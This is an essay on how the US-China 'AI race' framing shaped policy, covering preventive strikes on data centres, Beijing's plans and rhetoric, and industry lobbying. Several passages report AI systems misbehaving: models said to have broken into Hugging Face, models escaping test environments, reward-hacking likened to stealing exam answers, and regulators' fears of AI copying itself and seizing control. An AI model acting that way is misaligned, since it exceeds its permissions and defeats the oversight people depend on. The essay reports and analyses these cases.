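Nuclear weapons also discourage preventive attack. Suppose bombing a rival's data centres carried a 5% risk of a nuclear war that would do ten times as much harm as the dispute is worth. That risk alone adds an expected loss of half the dispute's value, and in the example no belief about AGI would then justify attacking. A leader who thought domination by the rival was as bad as nuclear war might still attack. Otherwise the main danger is covert sabotage, which governments might think they could carry out without starting a war.

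### Governments and analysts

Governments have considered preventive attacks on weapons programmes before. In 1963 and 1964 American officials studied ways of destroying China's nuclear facilities before its first test, and approached Moscow about cooperating. They decided against an attack, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites. Neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons. China and the United States both can, so these cases are poor precedents for an attack by one on the other's AI industry.

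Preventive thinking about AGI is much easier to find among analysts. In August 2026 CNAS recommended that Washington run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The lead author, Jacob Stokes, who had worked on national security in the Obama administration, suggested that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and described missile strikes as the final and most dangerous option, as quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. But he also wrote that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. An analyst can want plans for stopping AGI without being certain it would be decisive, because making plans takes little effort.

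Making such proposals in public is riskier. In *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times responded that Stokes's proposals were close to official Washington's thinking, since a founder of the think tank had gone on to run Asia policy at the White House. The newspaper thus treated a private analyst's contingency planning as evidence of what the American government might do. An official in Beijing who took the same view could reasonably start hardening Chinese data centres or preparing to retaliate.

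No government is publicly known to have adopted a plan to attack a rival's data centres to prevent AGI. A government would keep such a plan secret, so this is only weak evidence that none exists. Stokes's call for an exercise suggests he did not think American agencies had worked the problem through. Iran has fired missiles at Amazon data centres, according to TechRadar, but it did so during a war and not to stop anyone from building AGI.

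The closest thing to a documented preventive policy is the American restriction on chip sales to China. Sullivan's aim of keeping the largest possible lead would limit a rival's future strength, and Washington has pursued it for years without using force. China has had reason to avoid war during that time, because its companies have been catching up with the help of American chips and published research and would lose both.

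## How China has reacted

China was trying to catch up in AI years before Washington began to talk of AGI as a weapon. Since then Xi Jinping has given speeches about AI, ministries have issued rules, state newspapers have run editorials, and scholars and company heads have published opinions. American commentators tend to quote any of these as China's view, though they carry very different weight. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter survey of three leading researchers, suggests that scholars seldom contradict the Party line but have a good deal of freedom where the leadership has not settled on a view. Most of the remarks in the survey come from speeches in Chinese to Chinese audiences, so they were probably not meant to mislead foreigners.

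To support critics of the superweapon framing, evidence would have to show that American talk about AGI, rather than chip controls or a new American model, changed what Beijing does. Hostile remarks alone would not show this.

### AlphaGo and the 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that began in China. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, and the authorities stopped live broadcasts of the match. Two months later the State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan called for China to keep pace with the world's leaders by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

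Two professors who had advised on China's 2017 AI plan told The New York Times that Lee Sedol's defeat by AlphaGo had been a Sputnik moment for Chinese officials. The plan itself gave a different reason, that the major developed countries had made AI a strategy for competitiveness and national security. The Obama administration had published its own AI research strategy the previous October. The recorded reasons for Beijing's change of policy are therefore a demonstration of AI and a foreign government's strategy, and neither is a claim that AI would let one country dominate the rest. Putin's remark that the leader in AI would rule the world came six weeks after the Chinese plan.

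AlphaGo may also get too much credit. Four Chinese agencies issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, two months after the match with Lee, so they had probably started work on it before the match. Chinese scientists did not need Americans to suggest superintelligence to them either. According to Logogram, Huang Tiejun of Peking University wrote in 2015 about a "superbrain" that might improve itself and surpass humanity. He was hopeful, though he acknowledged that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen".

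Xi's own language about AI has changed little since then. In October 2018 he told the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, that AI was a strategic question of whether China could seize the opportunities of a new technological revolution. In May 2026 Yu Xiaohui (2026), the head of a state research academy, cited the same phrase in the Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*. A reader who first saw the phrase in 2026 might mistake it for a response to Trump.

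The Politburo first called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng* in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The term is the usual Chinese for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, so translators can make the same sentence sound like a bid for superintelligence or an industrial policy. The Politburo gave no reason for the call, but the timing suggests it was a response to ChatGPT.

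### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China commission officially proposed racing China to AGI. If such proposals provoke Beijing, a visible response should have followed, but Beijing announced no AGI project of its own. In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that reckless competition between countries over AI would become a "grey rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. He did not name the commission or the United States. Xi had been calling for international governance of AI since October 2023, so Ding was only stating an existing position more sharply.

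Chinese state investors did put up more money that winter. In January they registered a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan. The same month, the state-owned Bank of China promised the AI industry 1 trillion yuan in financial support over five years, a few days after Trump presented Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres. The timing is weak evidence that China was matching the United States. The AI fund drew on the third national chip fund, which Beijing had set up in May 2024, before either Aschenbrenner's essays or the commission's report. A large bank also needs more than a few days to design a five-year programme, though it could have hurried the announcement.

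In April 2025 Xi held a second Politburo study session on AI. He asked for concentrated work on advanced chips and basic software, and for AI development strongly oriented towards applications. American controls had worsened China's shortage of advanced chips.

### The American Action Plan and the Chinese one

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race*. Three days later Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Many foreign reports described the two plans as rival bids to lead the world.

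Li's plan cannot have been a reply to the text of the American one, because three days is too short for a government to negotiate a 13-point diplomatic document internally. He presented it at an annual conference scheduled long in advance. He may well have had American policy in mind, since he complained that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and mentioned the limited supply of chips. But he was complaining about access to the technology, and did not accuse anyone of building a weapon.

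The proposal led to a new organisation, which started in July 2026 with 29 founding members, according to Beijing Review's *Adapting to Change, Acting by Circumstances* (2026). If American talk of dominance helped produce it, the result was a diplomatic contest for the support of poorer countries, which does not speed up anyone's development of AI models.

### Adoption first

In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, the closest thing China has to a national AI strategy for the rest of the decade. According to *Communists and AI* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, the plan's main targets are for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A country could meet both targets with models a year behind the best American ones.

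The AI Plus slogan also predates the American declarations of 2024. Li Qiang used it in his annual report to the legislature in March of that year, three months before Aschenbrenner's essays and eight months before the commission's recommendation. AI Plus was therefore a real change of policy, driven mainly by the domestic search for a new source of growth. *Vedomosti* focuses on the domestic danger of unemployment. In November 2025 Chen Deli of DeepSeek told a conference in Wuzhen that AI might eliminate most jobs within 10 to 20 years and severely disrupt society.

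By August 2026, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, in the state-run Global Times, put the number of people using generative AI in China above 600 million, adoption among larger manufacturers above 30%, and the core industries of the "intelligent economy" above 1 trillion yuan. The last figure matches the 2017 plan's target for 2030, if officials are counting the same companies.

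In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual conference that AGI was a certainty but only the starting point, and that the goal was superintelligence. Some Americans took this as evidence that Chinese companies were in the race after all. One analyst quoted in NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) said that Alibaba's vision of AGI was "directly based on Alibaba's business model", since the company dominates the Chinese market for cloud computing. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said that the goal was grandiose but that "in reality, they're selling cloud services".

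They are probably right about the motive, but OpenAI and Anthropic also sell computing services and are still trying to build very powerful systems. Wu's speech shows that superintelligence had become a respectable ambition for a large Chinese company, but not that the state shared that ambition, and no state programme followed. Yang Qingfeng (2026), a philosopher at Fudan University, reports that colleagues consider superintelligence a new sales pitch or a form of entertainment, though he thinks it matters philosophically.

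### Mythos

Early in 2026 Xi told ministers and provincial leaders that AI was the most striking of the new technologies and comparable to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, according to a Substack essay by Zhao Minglan, a critic of the government. All three comparisons are with technologies that spread through whole economies rather than with a weapon such as the atomic bomb.

In an article that June in *Hongqi Wengao*, a magazine published by *Qiushi*, Yang Jianlei (2026) described AI as a general-purpose tool of production, neither a mysterious "digital life" nor an all-powerful black box. He warned that panic about machines replacing people and blind faith in algorithms could both lead to strategic misjudgement. He wrote that China still lacked its own supply of advanced training chips, and he expected the blockade and huge demand at home to push Chinese engineers away from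 the Western habit of relying on ever more computing power and electricity. He also expected China's advantages in power supply, factories and data to matter more as AI moved into industry.

By then an American model had provoked a stronger reaction than any American speech. When Anthropic released Mythos to selected users, its ability to find security flaws automatically alarmed Beijing, which pressed Chinese companies to match it, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint (2026). In August the Chinese company Z.AI claimed to have done so. This is the clearest known case of Beijing speeding up AI development because of something an American laboratory had done. The report does not name the officials or describe how they pressed companies, so it is unclear whether this was a state programme or a few urgent, informal requests.

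Mythos's use against Chinese networks gave Beijing enough reason to react, even without anyone saying that Mythos would decide the contest between states. But outsiders had only Anthropic's description and the accounts of a few users to go on, so some of what Beijing learned about Mythos must have come from Anthropic's own words.

Chinese scientists were worried about the same capabilities. In April 2026 Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University signed a statement in London with Western researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. According to Tsinghua University (2026), the signatories warned that within a year groups with limited technical skill might gain some of the hacking abilities of states. They proposed joint defence against criminals and terrorists, a danger both governments would share.

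### Xi in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a call for open and shared development, more awareness of risk, respect for different civilisations, and better global governance. He said AI should always remain under human control and compared it to a fine horse that should run "both fast and steadily". A *Qiushi* commentary on the speech (2026) took its headline from that image. Mint reports that he also called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. These remarks were plainly aimed at the American ban on selling advanced chips.

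In the same speech, a Chinese leader talked about losing control of AI and objected to American chip controls. He did not mention claims that AGI would make its first owner supreme. China's practical commitments were modest. It would offer 5,000 training places to developing countries over five years and bring its AI weather-warning system to 30 of them.

A week later, after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote on *Qiushi*'s website that the risk of losing control was real and no longer science fiction. Zhong compared the models to an examination candidate who climbs out of the hall to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. Zhong quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of complete loss of control and Yann LeCun's view that such fears are projections of human behaviour. Zhong blamed the American preference for leaving AI to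 the market and called for faster regulation, but ruled out refusing to develop AI.

An article in the business press proposed more specific restraints than anything in Xi's speech. Huxiu's *When AI Starts Building Itself* (2026), reprinted from the Economic Observer two days before the speech, is about recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion. Its writer thinks existing systems manage only a weak form of this, and that several countries deploying military versions would intensify an arms race. The article sorts systems into five levels. Ordinary research assistants, at the bottom, would need no extra rules. At the top, where an AI runs the whole self-improvement loop alone, unsupervised development would be banned and every experiment would need an international assessment. For the levels in between, the main principle is to keep any one system from proposing,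 making and evaluating its own changes.

American writing about an AI race was also reaching ordinary Chinese readers. In August a columnist on the Sina finance portal, Yu Huashen (2026), summarised Aschenbrenner's essays, including his forecast of AGI before 2030 and the technological contest between states. But Yu's article was about human extinction, and it presented the essays next to the work of Oxford philosophers on the long-term future. Aschenbrenner had written to alarm Washington about China, while Yu used the essays to warn Chinese readers that safety research was lagging. At least one Chinese reader, then, took something other than the superweapon claim from the essays. No comparable evidence exists for China's leadership.

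### "Cold War playbook"

The argument over American safety warnings peaked in September 2026. On the 10th, Guangming Online carried a Global Times report, under an alarming headline, that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The warning came from the American outlet Axios. Cowhig (2026) translated the report in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*.

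Two days later Dario Amodei published his call to pace the frontier, and the tone changed. The next day Global Times called Anthropic's appeal a "Cold War playbook" meant to hold China back with technological barriers and preserve an American monopoly. On Monday the 14th China Daily described the agreement among Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk as a "coordinated play" and compared their plan to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list. The foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was milder. Channel NewsAsia's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) quotes him as saying that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would serve nobody's interests. Mint also attributes "Cold War playbook" to the ministry, but the fuller quotations suggest that the phrase came from Global Times.

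The editorials had some basis, because to a Chinese reader Amodei's offer to slow down came with a plan to keep China behind. According to Mint, he had written that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" to the world, and that the United States should keep its chip controls and take other measures to slow China. He had a reason to combine the controls with a slowdown, since American companies would lose some of their lead if they slowed down alone. Suppose Chinese models are nine months behind and American companies take a year to do six months' work. If Chinese companies keep their pace, the gap shrinks to three months. If chip controls slow them by the same amount, it stays at nine.

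Chinese commentators suspected commercial motives as well as political ones. Huxiu's *The Last AI Humans Will Build* (2026), reprinted from the technology site APPSO, argues that outside safety audits would keep smaller companies out of the market because only the leading ones could afford them. Those companies also argue that stronger AI is needed to defend against dangerous AI, so every warning becomes a reason to build more. The article is equally harsh about Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who dismissed the warnings and sells the chips. Yesky's *AI Building AI* points out that when Anthropic made an earlier appeal, it had just filed for a stock market listing and in February had dropped its promise to pause training if risks became unmanageable. American critics made both complaints too.

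On the same Sunday that Global Times attacked Amodei, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI and national security. Mint reports that he called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and the main battleground of rivalry with the United States. This is the closest a senior Chinese official has come to the American language of a race. He also listed threats to Party rule, critical infrastructure, data and the military. Catherine Thorbecke observed in her Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that he did not mention human extinction. He put threats to social stability first, including deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare", and put cyberattacks second. Puel's *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026) similarly treats China's race for AI as inseparable from the need to preserve Party control.

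Chen's article came out a day after Amodei's, which left a minister little time to write a reply. He named a specific American threat, the hacking ability of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Since he runs the security service, he also has an institutional interest in describing technology as a battleground. He called for stronger AI security in all areas but announced no new programme.

The closest thing to a direct Chinese reply to American talk of dominance came from outside government. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank, told a conference in Malaysia that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". According to ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026), he recommended open-source AI to prevent this and hinted that China's control of rare earths could limit the American military's use of AI. Both are ways to deny an opponent the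 benefit of a lead without China having to reach AGI first.

### Warnings that Beijing issued itself

Chinese regulators had been writing about the risk of losing control of AI for two years, which makes the official dismissal of American fears harder to interpret. According to Channel NewsAsia, an AI safety framework issued in September 2024 under the direction of the cyberspace regulator included the risk that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, develop self-awareness and compete with humans for control. The September 2025 version added that this might follow a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. In May 2026 three agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and required developers to be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. Officials have also begun drafting a compulsory safety standard for agents.

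Those rules changed policy. The first framework came two months before the call for a Manhattan Project, and the regulator updates it every September, so American rhetoric does not explain the timing. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the regulator, asked for particular vigilance about models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. The obvious precedent was the attack on Hugging Face in July.

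Beijing rejects slowing down. Gao Wen, who runs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and advises the government on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that development was the main thing and that China should not restrict it merely out of fear. According to Sia.ru, a Russian site relaying the South China Morning Post, he would limit only systems that can exceed their design or change their own goals. That exception is significant, since a self-improving AI might do both. But China Daily has published a dissenting view, an interview headlined *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry* with an expert who worried that a superintelligence might turn out "super-malevolent". Huang Tiejun signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, then later said that people should build better shields rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp.

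China delayed AI releases in 2023, when companies held back their chatbots for months until the regulator had finished its rules. This is weak evidence that Beijing would hold back research, because the delay applied to domestic releases and was largely meant to control what the chatbots could say.

On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order changed no budget or export rule, so it was close to an experiment with words alone. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the scholar Jiang Yuhao wrote in a Chinese policy journal that new terminology would not solve AI's economic problems. He argued that heavy investment had mainly benefited data-centre operators and software developers, while productivity elsewhere stagnated. Jiang treated the American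 claim as a sign of weakness, much as Soviet engineers treated Star Wars.

### The "intelligence explosion" in *Qiushi*

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* published an article on global AI governance under the name Qing Yuan (2026). The article warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", which could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan considered this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

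The passage is one sentence in a long article. The surrounding text covers deepfakes of politicians, attacks on city water and power systems, and military AI that could escalate a conflict through a misjudgement. The article also discusses inequality at length, citing World Bank figures that a few rich countries have 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. It calls the intelligence explosion *zhineng baofa*, which some Chinese readers take to mean only a burst of intelligence. Articles in the Chinese press about the original 1965 idea use *zhineng baozha*, and *baozha* is the ordinary word for a bomb going off. The writer may have chosen the softer word deliberately or not noticed the difference.

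The article's content is hardly new, since the cyberspace regulator's frameworks had described a sudden leap and a contest for control a year earlier. But *Qiushi* has a higher standing, because officials study it to learn how the leadership thinks. Some readers still took the article as the journal's opinion, not a shift in policy. It recommends more cooperation but does not propose slowing down. Like Xi's speech, it objects to what countries do. It blames the lack of cooperation on "individual countries" that treat AI as a security matter, repeatedly impose unilateral export controls and form exclusive clubs. The writer thinks these actions have eroded trust between the great powers and obstructed work on military AI and joint risk assessment.

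Aschenbrenner combined the idea that AI might improve itself very rapidly with the idea that the first country to get there would win. The article accepts the first idea but doesn't mention the second. A leader who believed only the first would have much less reason to race than one who expected to control the result. Xi's own view is unknown, and the article may have been meant to sound cooperative, since it appeared in a journal read abroad, three days before he met Trump.

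Later articles returned to familiar themes. On 26 November Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a research institute linked to the intelligence services, wrote in the Party newspaper Study Times that security competition was shifting from equipment to algorithms. According to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), he accused unnamed countries of using their technological superiority to contain rivals by decoupling and breaking supply chains, and proposed less dependence on foreign technology and larger strategic stockpiles. On 1 December Zhang Hongshi (2026), a provincial academy head, recommended audits, testing, legal liability and human backup for high-risk systems in a People's Daily column, but did not call for development to stop.

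### Whether Beijing is aiming at AGI

Specialists disagree about how to interpret this record. The newsletter ChinaTalk published an exchange on the question in 2025, and the question has become more pressing as Chinese companies have grown more ambitious.

Those who think Beijing is not racing to AGI rely mainly on plans and budgets. The government's AI Plus plan measures success by adoption. In *China's AI Strategy*, the political economist Di Dongsheng expects the American AI bubble to burst and considers the Chinese industry more resilient. His translators contrast an American pursuit of superintelligence with a Chinese preference for specific uses. A China specialist on the podcast *China's Not the Problem. We Are* draws a similar contrast, describing Americans as set on building "almost machine god". Kyle Chan, the lead author of a 2025 RAND study of Chinese industrial policy, described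 state support for every layer of the AI industry, from chips to applications. That breadth fits either view, because a government would want all of it for economic growth and would need most of it for AGI.

The other side relies on what Chinese companies say and do. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2023 that AGI was his aim, before the American declarations of the following year. In July 2026 Z.AI's co-founder, Tang Jie, told employees that the company would spend the next two years on AI that can improve itself, which he called the "Touch High Project", and large sums on "extreme safety governance". The LessWrong post reports that Z.AI wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist considers self-improvement a very plain idea. On 10 September researchers in China posted a paper on building "the last AI built by humans". According to Live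 Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, they are concerned with the soaring cost of developing models by hand. China is short of chips, so it has its own reason to want AI that makes research cheaper.

The LessWrong post concludes that Chinese companies are becoming convinced of AGI but not of superintelligence. This fits the statements of 2026 better than claims that China is uninterested in AGI or is running a secret crash programme. It would also explain why some Chinese engineers sound relaxed. They told the Wall Street Journal that extinction was a distant concern while their models trailed American ones by months. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggested in the Journal that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things. If she is right, the calm could end as Chinese models catch up, whatever Americans say.

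Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI in Beijing and Singapore, thinks Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. If he is right, the two governments could want the same safeguards while distrusting each other's reasons. But safety experts don't set the pace of development. Mint describes government offices and laboratories that put catching up first, and an official who believes China can't compete without AI has reason to press for speed even without believing in superintelligence.

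It is harder to tell whether China is pursuing AGI than whether the Soviet Union was pursuing the atomic bomb, because Stalin ordered the Soviet project, whereas Z.AI can pursue self-improving AI for two years without a Politburo decision, as long as no one stops it. American officials looking for a Chinese AGI effort could then point to Z.AI's project, and Chinese officials could truthfully reply that the state's plan is about factories and hospitals.

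## How the framing works inside the United States

Americans have been finding evidence of a Chinese race for AI since 2017, and this evidence can change American policy whether or not China is racing. When a president or company head calls AI decisive, Congress, regulators, investors and voters hear it first. They can respond by spending money, dropping safety rules or restricting trade, even if nobody in Beijing heard the claim. They can also treat foreign events that happened for other reasons as proof of a race, without any Chinese reaction to the claim.

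### Three foreign signals

In 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian pupils on the first day of the school year that the leader in AI would rule the world. He added that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge of AI as it shared its nuclear technology, but American writers seldom quote that part. Three days later Elon Musk wrote that competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. Americans came to cite Putin's remark as proof that hostile governments already saw AI as a route to world power, but it showed only what one president chose to tell schoolchildren. Russia had no national AI strategy until October 2019, and its companies have never come close to leading the field.

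China's AI plan of July 2017 was a better reason for concern, because it set targets and had government backing. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the journalist Yi-Ling Lu dates American fears of losing an AI race to the plan's publication. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as important as the space race.

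The journalist Garrison Lovely thought the plan's targets were much less dramatic. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* converts the 2030 goal for the core AI industry, 1 trillion yuan, to about $190 billion in 2024 dollars. Market forecasters already expected China to reach $155 billion by then, and the United States $224 billion. Lovely concluded that Beijing was planning ordinary industrial growth. His comparison leaves out the plan's 10 trillion yuan target for AI-related industries and its section on sharing AI research between civilian and military bodies. But he is right that officials who expected AGI by 2030 would probably have set a much higher figure.

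On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on many tests. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry but also welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI.

Americans used R1 to defend contradictory policies. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, said it showed that Trump had been right to cancel Biden's executive order on AI, which had made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. But Trump cancelled the order on the day R1 came out, so R1 can't have been his reason. Dario Amodei argued that R1 made controls on chip exports more important. Nvidia's Jensen Huang drew the opposite lesson from China's progress, calling the controls "a failure" that had only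 given China more incentive to develop its own industry, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

R1 showed that a private Chinese company, owned by a hedge fund, could stay within a few months of the leading American laboratories with fewer chips. The company's founder wanted to build AGI, and the government had noticed him, since Premier Li Qiang invited him to a meeting on the day of the release, but none of this amounts to a state programme to reach AGI first.

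### The commission's evidence

When the U.S.-China commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in November 2024, one of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely searched the commission's 793-page annual report for evidence of this and found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States build it. Reuters printed Helberg's claim without challenge in a story of about 300 words, which far more people would read than the report.

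At least one expert witness had described Chinese AI to the commissioners mainly as a commercial effort. That testimony, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covered investment trends, the institutions behind commercial development, Chinese regulation and the effect of American limits on investment.

Lovely also listed mistakes that suggest the report's writers did not know the subject well. They referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI a model. These errors have no bearing on China's intentions, and Lovely did not claim to know that China wasn't racing. He asked why the commissioners had left out solid evidence if they had any. The question is fair because one good example would have strengthened their case with Congress.

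Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, gave a reason for racing that doesn't depend on evidence about Beijing. He told Axios (2025) that AGI seemed to be "the direction that everyone is headed" and that he thought it critical for the United States to get there first. Someone who is sure that AGI will be decisive finds it hard to believe that a rival government isn't pursuing it, so the belief that AGI is a superweapon takes the place of evidence of a Chinese programme.

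Gwern Branwen, a well-known writer on AI, replied to Lovely with a report from the physicist Steve Hsu, who had long predicted that Chinese science would overtake the West. After meeting investors, officials and researchers in China in 2024, Hsu said he had found no interest in an AI arms race, and that the Chinese expected to catch up a few years after any American breakthrough and then make more money from it. These are one visitor's impressions, but they run against what he had predicted.

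Branwen then asked what the United States would do if it reached AGI a year before China. It could sabotage Chinese laboratories, threaten to bomb them, sell China the technology, or enjoy a year of rapid growth before China caught up. He doubted that advocates of racing had chosen one of these options, and thought the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked themselves the same question once Germany was no longer a contender.

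### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, made a broader case in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a May 2025 paper that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the stronger versions of the race story come almost exclusively from the West and do not reflect how China describes or develops AI. He adds that many prominent people who tell the story benefit from it through investments, looser rules or influence. He thinks a race to AGI does exist, but mainly between American companies.

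In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke add that most influential policy advisers in China see current AI methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. Lu writes in Transformer that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state-led AGI project would need. Lu also notes that the Chinese company Zhipu, now Z.AI, raised around $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI.

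The word "fiction" suits 2025 better than late 2026. By late 2026, Beijing had reportedly pressed companies to match Anthropic's Mythos, and Z.AI had turned to self-improving AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence about who tells the story is stronger than his evidence that it is false, because people can profit from a true story. If the story was false in 2025 and became truer afterwards, it may have been a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense, but Chinese companies may also have simply grown more ambitious as their models improved.

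### What the companies wanted

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim then studied how technology companies and their allies had used the story in Washington. "When the Chips Are Down", a historical study by Rendall and colleagues, is dated 28 April 2026. Lu's article draws heavily on that paper and follows the argument from 2017 through congressional testimony, company submissions, advertisements, investments and officials' careers. The examples in this table come from Lu's article.

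| Who | What they wanted | How China came into it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, 2018 | Freedom to develop technologies such as facial recognition | Otherwise Americans would fall behind Chinese competitors |
| Palantir and Scale AI | More Pentagon spending on AI | China was outspending the United States, according to Scale AI's chief executive |
| OpenAI, 2025 | More data centres, more government use of AI, and looser copyright rules | China featured in every proposal |
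| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls | China could overtake the United States if it built powerful AI first |
| Nvidia | Looser chip controls | America wins by selling its technology to the world |

Anthropic and Nvidia have incompatible views on how to beat China, but they share that aim. Their disagreement has continued, and in 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper with two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States keeps its lead in computing power, and in the other, authoritarian governments set the rules for AI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

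The idea of a race with China survived the change from Biden to Trump because its meaning shifted, from mainly a race to AGI to mainly a race for market share. A network that included the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, the research groups CSET and RAND, and Anthropic influenced Biden's officials, some of whom came to think that whoever reached AGI first would dominate permanently. Trump appointed people from a different network, with ties to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel. His AI adviser Sriram Krishnan called talk of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had all but disproved. David Sacks defined winning as the world running on American technology.

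Lu reports an early use of the argument to seek government funding. According to The New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that this was only a sales pitch.

This kind of history shows who used the argument and what they asked for, but not what officials would have done without it. The Pentagon would probably have bought more AI anyway, since the technology was improving quickly. Lu discloses that her publication's main funder is the foundation that paid for CSET and RAND's work in the Biden years, though she still criticises that network.

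### The argument against rules

Industry has used the idea of an AI race to resist new rules since the mid-2010s, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that when he mentions China in private meetings, policymakers who had favoured regulation begin to talk about helping American companies win (reported in Responsible Statecraft).

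In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz financed a website warning that a California bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but gave a different reason. He said it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether they were used for something risky.

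According to Lawfare, advertisements and lobbyists used the same argument the following year to promote a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The House passed the moratorium in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, so the race argument can fail even with politicians who distrust China. In December, Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and again cited a race with adversaries.

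The legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he accepts national security as the goal but argues that deregulation doesn't serve it. He rejects three assumptions behind the case for deregulation: that a lead gained by moving faster will last, that rules slow companies down badly, and that the extra speed makes the country safer overall. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months, so the United States would be giving up lasting protections for a brief advantage. He also expects weaker oversight to make biological weapons easier for small groups to obtain and AGI harder to control.

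Abiri's first objection is convincing if AI is an ordinary technology, but much less so if AGI is a superweapon. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of a few months might be enough if AI began to improve itself very quickly, and Abiri's figures cannot rule that out. His evidence on the second assumption is thin because much of the research on whether rules hold back innovation concerns environmental regulation. Car makers facing emissions limits may be a poor guide to AI companies that release new models every few months. His point about control is the hardest to answer, because the more powerful AGI turns out to be, the worse it is to build it carelessly.

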